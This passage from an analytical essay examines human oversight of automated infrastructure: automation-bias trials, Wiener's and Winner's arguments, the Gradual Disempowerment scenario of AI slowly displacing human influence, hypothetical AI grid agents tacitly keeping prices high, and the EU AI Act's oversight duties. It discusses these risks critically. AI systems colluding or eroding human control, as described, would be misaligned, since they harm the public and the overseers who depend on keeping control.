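Governments often respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to review the algorithm's recommendations. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may disregard the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies require. The policies then create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails.

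Green would make the agency justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. By that standard, before turning SMART on, the FAA should have published a test of how well local managers catch bad advice.

Green's proposal fits infrastructure only in part. He writes about government decisions such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where a judge may never learn that a decision was wrong. Control room staff have a better chance to learn from mistakes because they can often see the result within minutes, such as an overloaded line or a growing queue. Public approval of every software update would also be unworkable in a network that changes its settings all day. Approval could instead cover the system's purpose, its limits and the evidence for its safeguards.

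Complacency does the most harm when a system is reliable enough to make reviewers relax but still makes dangerous mistakes. People keep checking a system that often fails, and inattention does little harm if a system almost never fails. One way to avoid this problem is to let the machine work unsupervised on the parts it does much better than people, and to give people whole tasks of their own instead of having them monitor the machine.

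Even a good reviewer may not represent the people a decision affects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that oversight should also be judged by whether those people can understand, question and reshape the decision. An engineer may carefully check the signal timings Google suggests, but someone waiting to cross the road has no part in that check.

Better design can improve human review of algorithmic advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points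 higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signals would give false reassurance if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

The format of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning helped them most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow bad advice, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

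A more promising approach is to have people think before they see the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions the AI was unsure about. Seeing the AI's two best answers helped people when the AI was right but did not meaningfully help them when it was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly favours combining independent human and AI judgements over giving people AI advice.

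Suppose an AI is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no decisions and a person in 80 per cent. If they decide separately and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of cases. The AI's other errors lead to disagreements, which reveal that one of them is wrong. If the person sees the AI's advice first, they might catch only 20 per cent of its errors, about the rate for inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram study. Then 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 per cent of decisions are wrong without anyone noticing, four times as many as when they decide separately.

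Separate judgements take more work because somebody has to settle each disagreement between the person and the AI, and in this example they disagree in 26 per cent of cases. FAA managers planning for a storm several hours away might have time for that, at least on a sample of days, but pilots with half a minute left do not.

### Differences that affect public influence

Fixed rules can fail as unexpectedly as trained models, as they did in AT&T's switches and Ohio's relays, but they are usually easier to repair. AT&T's engineers traced the failure to one misplaced instruction, and ERCOT's staff corrected a pricing formula by entering a missing number. By contrast, Waymo's first corrections for construction zones failed, and the company needs more driving to find out whether the next ones work. With trained models, public authorities therefore have to rely more on tests and permits than on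 reading the rules.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee more public influence. A separate agency could quickly restrict Waymo, a private company, while the FAA, a government agency, regulates itself. Having an independent regulator seems to matter more than who owns the system.

Controlling each participant may not be enough when the trouble comes from how they interact, as on Braess's roads. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical future grid on which AI agents trade electricity. The agents could all rush to buy or sell at once, or keep prices high without explicit agreement. The scenario shows a real difficulty for regulators, who might inspect one agent, find nothing wrong and gain little by switching it off. Rules for all participants, such as a toll or common relay settings, are more likely to help.

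The cases differ in whether the harm they cause can be reversed. A regulator can order refunds after a pricing error, but nobody can undo a mid-air collision, so safety systems need more public scrutiny before they start. Handovers also differ in how easily people can reverse them. A city can send police officers to a junction within hours, while a telephone company would need years to rebuild its switchboards. The FAA could still drop SMART quickly because its staff planned without it a few months ago, but that will become harder if they get out of practice.

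### Where automation added control

Automation has sometimes given people more information and control. SCOOT gave traffic engineers current estimates of queues. TCAS warns pilots about aircraft they may be unable to see. Staff at AT&T's operations centre could watch long-distance switches across the country, which no switchboard supervisor could have done.

The public has gained some influence too. Strowger's switch stopped operators from diverting a customer's calls. A utility dispatcher in 1930 worked from private tables of costs, while today anyone can read PJM's tariff and look up its prices. A legislature can also change the generation schedule by imposing a carbon charge.

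In these power and telephone examples, automation replaced personal discretion with a rule that applied to everyone. A written rule is easier to challenge than thousands of private judgements, as long as outsiders can find out what the rule is and some authority can change it. Route apps also apply a consistent objective, but no public body has clear authority to change it. Transport for London, by contrast, gave pedestrians priority at some crossings just by changing the traffic signals' settings. If police officers had been directing the traffic, it would have had to retrain them and rely on them to follow the new instructions at busy times.

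## Can societies steer systems they do not understand?

Transport for London gave pedestrians priority at a few crossings without first having to explain the whole road network to anyone. Four arguments suggest that this kind of influence will not last. Machines may act too fast for people to correct them, people may adjust their aims to suit the machines, citizens may be unable to follow the reasons for decisions, and institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. In each argument, people can stay formally in charge while losing the ability to change much.

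### Machines that outrun correction

The oldest argument comes from *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Wiener (1960), who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He accepted that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they built, but worried that they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would no longer help.

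He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The number of unsold bottles is

(bottles made per day − bottles sold per day) × days until someone stops production.

If the factory makes 10,000 more bottles a day than it sells, a six-month delay leaves about 1.8 million unsold. A factory with ten times the surplus would reach that number in 18 days, so its owner would have to notice the problem ten times as quickly to keep the loss the same.

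The owner could also set a limit, for example by having production stop whenever the warehouse holds 50,000 bottles. His reaction time then no longer matters, but he has to think of the limit beforehand. Wiener similarly concluded that people who start a fast process they can't interrupt had better be sure its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

He also separated a lack of control from a lack of information. He compared a lack of information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand because he can't feel where his limbs are. Similarly, FirstEnergy's staff in 2003 and Optus's in 2025 had ways to respond but did not know they needed to. In Spain, better information would have been little use in the last half minute, because nobody could have acted on it.

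Wiener's evidence included programs that learned to play draughts and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written such a program, replied in *Science* four months later. In the main passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put in comes out. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

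Much of Wiener's argument holds despite this reply because it does not require the machine to have a will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes a 1949 draft in which he predicted that machines would do what people asked, even when people should have asked for something else. A heating optimiser that runs at four in the morning may surprise its owner even though, as Samuel described, it follows an intention derived from the owner's. A trained model may be even more surprising because its aims depend partly on the examples used to train it.

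In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". Since then, AT&T's switches and Spain's grid have both failed faster than their operators could respond, and people changed the software or the rules afterwards. Operators could not override the systems in time, but people could still set constraints, and the public still had authority over whoever set them. Mistakes in those constraints become more serious, though, because nobody can correct them while the system is running.

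### Aims that adapt to the machinery

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) described a slower process, reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. It can begin innocently, as when a wish to talk to distant relatives becomes a need for telephone service, and then a need to maintain and extend a national network.

People then start to define success by measures that suit the equipment. Winner gives the example of the American college entrance test, which used multiple-choice questions that a computer could score. An official of the testing organisation feared that schools would stop valuing writing because the test did not measure it.

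The organisations that run large systems use their size to influence markets, regulators and what the public wants. Politicians may also support a system because its failure would be disastrous. Winner thought that people in power would take roughly the same steps to maintain such systems whatever their class or original motives. In his metaphor, someone is still steering the car, but the relationship between driver and car has become a problem.

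SCOOT fits this description quite well, because its detectors and its measure of success both count vehicles. PJM's capacity auction is a stronger example. It treats the forecast of peak demand as an amount to buy, so existing customers must pay for capacity to supply data centres that nobody has built yet. The auction offers no way to decide whether the region should supply all of them.

But people in power have not always taken the same steps. President Carter limited air conditioning during an energy shortage, and President Reagan removed the limits. Consumer advocates are contesting PJM's forecast, and London changed its crossings. Winner's claim seems right about whether a society will keep an essential network running, but too strong about how it will do so.

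*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes a more hopeful view of gradual change. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while remaining under human control. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last stage to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, gained much of the benefit of electric motors only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

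Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that control requires neither a perfectly behaved machine nor a person checking every output. Engineers can audit a system, limit what it can access, monitor its results and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Telephone and power engineers have long worked this way. For example, trunk reservation keeps rerouted calls from jamming a network, and nobody has to follow the individual calls.

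Slow adoption gives a society time to write rules, but the society also becomes more dependent in the meantime. By the time AT&T finished converting to dial, the rest of its business had developed around automatic switching. Redesigning a factory around its motors is also a form of the adaptation Winner described. Adoption can also be fast, even where safety is at stake. The FAA announced national coverage for SMART 50 days after its regional launch.

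### Reasons that citizens cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asks whether government by algorithm can be legitimate even when it works well. His argument has two main premises:

- Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the reasons for them.
- Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.

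Algorithms can therefore threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even if they never produce a bad result. Danaher models this argument on an objection to rule by experts, which holds that even if some people know best, others can reasonably reject their authority. He considers resisting such systems and helping people keep up with them, but doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value.

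Voters have influenced how power grids run for about a century, though few of them could explain reactive power. Their representatives set goals, such as a reliable supply, and enforce them through prices, licences and liability. To exert this influence, voters mainly need to know when the power fails or bills rise, and who is responsible.

However, this arrangement has depended on somebody in the chain understanding the system. After the blackout in Spain, investigators could trace the collapse to particular limits and settings, and other engineers could check their reasoning. If a trained model makes the decisions, there may be nobody who can do this. Its developer can report how often it was right in tests, but may be unable to explain a particular decision.

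How much people need an explanation depends on the decision. Hardly anyone wants to know why a particular traffic light turned red, and a reason for the general rule, such as giving people enough time to cross, is usually enough. But if a trained model chose which neighbourhoods would lose power in a shortage, residents would want to know why theirs was chosen, and telling them that the model did well in tests would be a poor answer.

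A decision can also be legitimate because of the body that makes it. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the commission's orders on electricity prices during the storm on that basis, without judging the engineering. Danaher could fairly answer that this doesn't solve the problem, because the commission then has to understand the system on the public's behalf.

### Institutions that no longer need people

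Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover by AI, simply because institutions came to depend on them less. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their work and their thinking.
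3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich through automation can spend the money on lobbying against regulation, for instance.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer obtain resources or influence events. At the extreme they may not survive, and the loss would be permanent.

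Most of the argument depends on the influence people have without trying. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens productive, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to consider which orders they might refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might be in the same position.

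Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing one system can put more strain on another. Suppose AI replaces most paid work, and a government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they depend on the government for money, while the government no longer depends on them for taxes. The researchers suggest measuring human influence, limiting what AI may do in some fields and strengthening democratic processes. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

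Such scenarios face a sociological critique that they leave out much of what societies do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He lists several missing mechanisms. People act on what they believe about AI, just as depositors who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail. People also organise, and their opponents organise against them. Countries with different institutions adopt technology at different speeds, and early choices, like the width of railway tracks, restrict later ones. Some people become attached to AI systems, while others resist because they feel their freedom is threatened.

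Jedlička's examples of resistance run from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. They make it less likely that a society would gradually lose its power without resisting, though they don't show that the resistance would succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and early choices that restrict later ones could make automation harder to reverse. He is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss governments restraining markets and explain why they expect this to fall short.

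The two sides differ partly over timing. A strike works while workers can still withhold something that matters. Workers would have a strong bargaining position if machines could do a tenth of the essential work, but a general strike might achieve very little if machines could do nearly all of it. Resistance would therefore have to come early, before most people had felt much harm.

Boston's telephone operators lost this kind of leverage to automatic exchanges, but workers can also lose a strike when no machine can replace them, as air traffic controllers did in 1981. The public still had influence over telephone companies after the operators lost their leverage. Australia's parliament, regulator and courts still put pressure on companies whose networks have not needed switchboard operators for decades. Authorities in Texas, Europe, Pennsylvania and California all changed what an automated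 system did, even though nobody could have done its work by hand as fast.

These cases are evidence against the idea that automating a system is enough to put it beyond public influence, but they are much weaker evidence about a society in which AI does most of the work. Former operators and their neighbours still voted, and most households still earned wages and paid taxes, so politicians had reasons to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with AI that could replace people in nearly every role at once, which no telephone exchange or grid optimiser did.

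Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes the economic part of this process as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use and displaces workers, who then can't afford basic needs. Chin suggests that most safeguards would have to come late in the chain, because people want capable AI for its benefits. For example, a society could manage how quickly it adopts AI or ensure that people's needs are met.

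Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical parallel. A very large sell order, followed by the reactions of trading algorithms, briefly wiped almost $1 trillion off American share values. The crash took minutes and followed a move to automated trading that had taken years. It illustrates well how a gradual handover can end in a sudden failure, but it is weaker evidence of lost public influence. In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, approved five-minute trading pauses for large companies' shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. It did so before publishing its full report on the crash, with the futures regulator, at the end of September.

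### What people need to understand

The stock market regulator introduced a remedy almost four months before it finished explaining the crash. "Understanding a system" can mean knowing how it works, knowing what it is doing to people, or knowing which setting to change. The infrastructure cases show how differently these can matter:

| Case | Did authorities know how it worked? | Could they see the effects? | Did they know what to change? | Result |
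|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas power prices, 2021 | Yes, the formula was public | Yes | Yes, the demand figure | Prices rose within a day but stayed high too long |
| PJM capacity prices | Only partly | Yes | Yes, the maximum price | The limit held prices down, but a shortage remained |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Not in detail | Yes | Yes, the permit | California stopped the trips within six days |
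| Optus emergency calls, 2025 | Engineers did | Not for about 13 hours | Only once they saw the fault | Help came too late for many callers |
| Route apps in Leonia, 2018 | Not in detail | Yes | Yes, access to the streets | A court struck down the closures |

Authorities could often manage without knowing exactly how a system worked, but they could do nothing about effects they couldn't see. Leonia's officials saw the apps' effects and knew what they wanted to change, but they lacked the legal power to do it. A full explanation of the software would not have given them that power.

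This also suggests why some private systems escape public authority. A driverless car is much harder to understand than a program that finds the fastest route, but California can restrict the car because its owner needs a permit. Route apps don't need one. New Jersey could have changed that by passing a law, so the gap in public authority did not result from the apps' complexity.

But steering by effects alone has limits. If the legislature in the two-station example raised its carbon charge by $10 a tonne each year, emissions would not fall for several years, and legislators might reasonably conclude that the policy had failed. An engineer who knew the two stations' costs could have told them beforehand how high the charge had to be before emissions would fall.

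Braess's road network is harder still to steer, because people stuck in traffic are likely to ask for another road, and in his example adding one slows everyone down. Somebody has to understand the mechanism well enough to predict this.

That person could be a market monitor, a university engineer or an inspector rather than a voter or a minister, provided they have access to the evidence and do not depend on the system's owner. Without such people, a public authority can still set a ceiling or withdraw a permit, but it may not find mistakes like those alleged in PJM's reliability model. Independent experts matter most for safety systems, because people can die when mistakes are discovered only through their effects, as happened before governments gave TCAS priority.

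### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is meant to secure some of this knowledge before a system goes into use. It places extensive duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

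The words "safety component" narrow the list considerably. The Act's preamble says such components directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the system to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring systems and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An AI system that warns of dangerous overloads would probably fit that description. One that schedules power stations might not, because its main job is to run the grid. But the Act's formal definition also includes a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so a lawyer could argue that a scheduling system belongs on the list.

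Air traffic management does not appear in this part of the Act. Driverless cars come mainly under the EU's vehicle approval laws. When legislators or the Commission add new rules to those laws, they must take the Act's requirements into account.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logging and test for accuracy and robustness. They must also design each system so that people can effectively oversee it. The people assigned to this job have to be able to:

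- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output when necessary;
- stop the system safely.

The Act requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority, and to keep logs for at least six months. These requirements are sensible for a control room where people have time to think, but they offer less protection in a collapse that lasts 24 seconds, and being aware of automation bias does not prevent the bias. The Act allows oversight to vary with the risk and with how independently the system works, which leaves room for limits that engineers build in beforehand.

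Most of these duties protect operator control. The Act does less for the wider public on infrastructure. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, and it requires public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, but it exempts critical infrastructure from both rules. Developers register most other high-risk systems on the Act's list in a largely public EU database, but they register infrastructure systems only with national authorities. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of a grid's safety systems could help an attacker, but it leaves citizens dependent on regulators to question these systems for them.

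The high-risk rules were due to take effect for infrastructure on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use when the rules begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An operator could therefore avoid the rules for years by installing a system before the deadline and making no significant changes to its design.

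Conventional optimisation may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A unit commitment program arguably does this, since it works out which power stations to start. But under the exclusions for established optimisation methods in the Commission's guidelines, most of these scheduling programs, and probably the original version of SCOOT, are not AI systems.

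The guidelines do not settle the matter, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. An operator might also bring part of an older system within the definition by adding a trained model, such as one that forecasts demand and sends the forecast straight to the optimiser. Even then, the high-risk duties would apply only if the model counted as a safety component.

This gap matters less for power markets, because other laws already govern the optimisers. ACER could change the rule for EUPHEMIA's price limit without deciding whether EUPHEMIA was AI. No equivalent regulator oversees the routing advice that route apps give. Even when these apps use trained models, they would probably not count as high-risk under the Act, because they exist to save drivers time, not to keep the road network safe.
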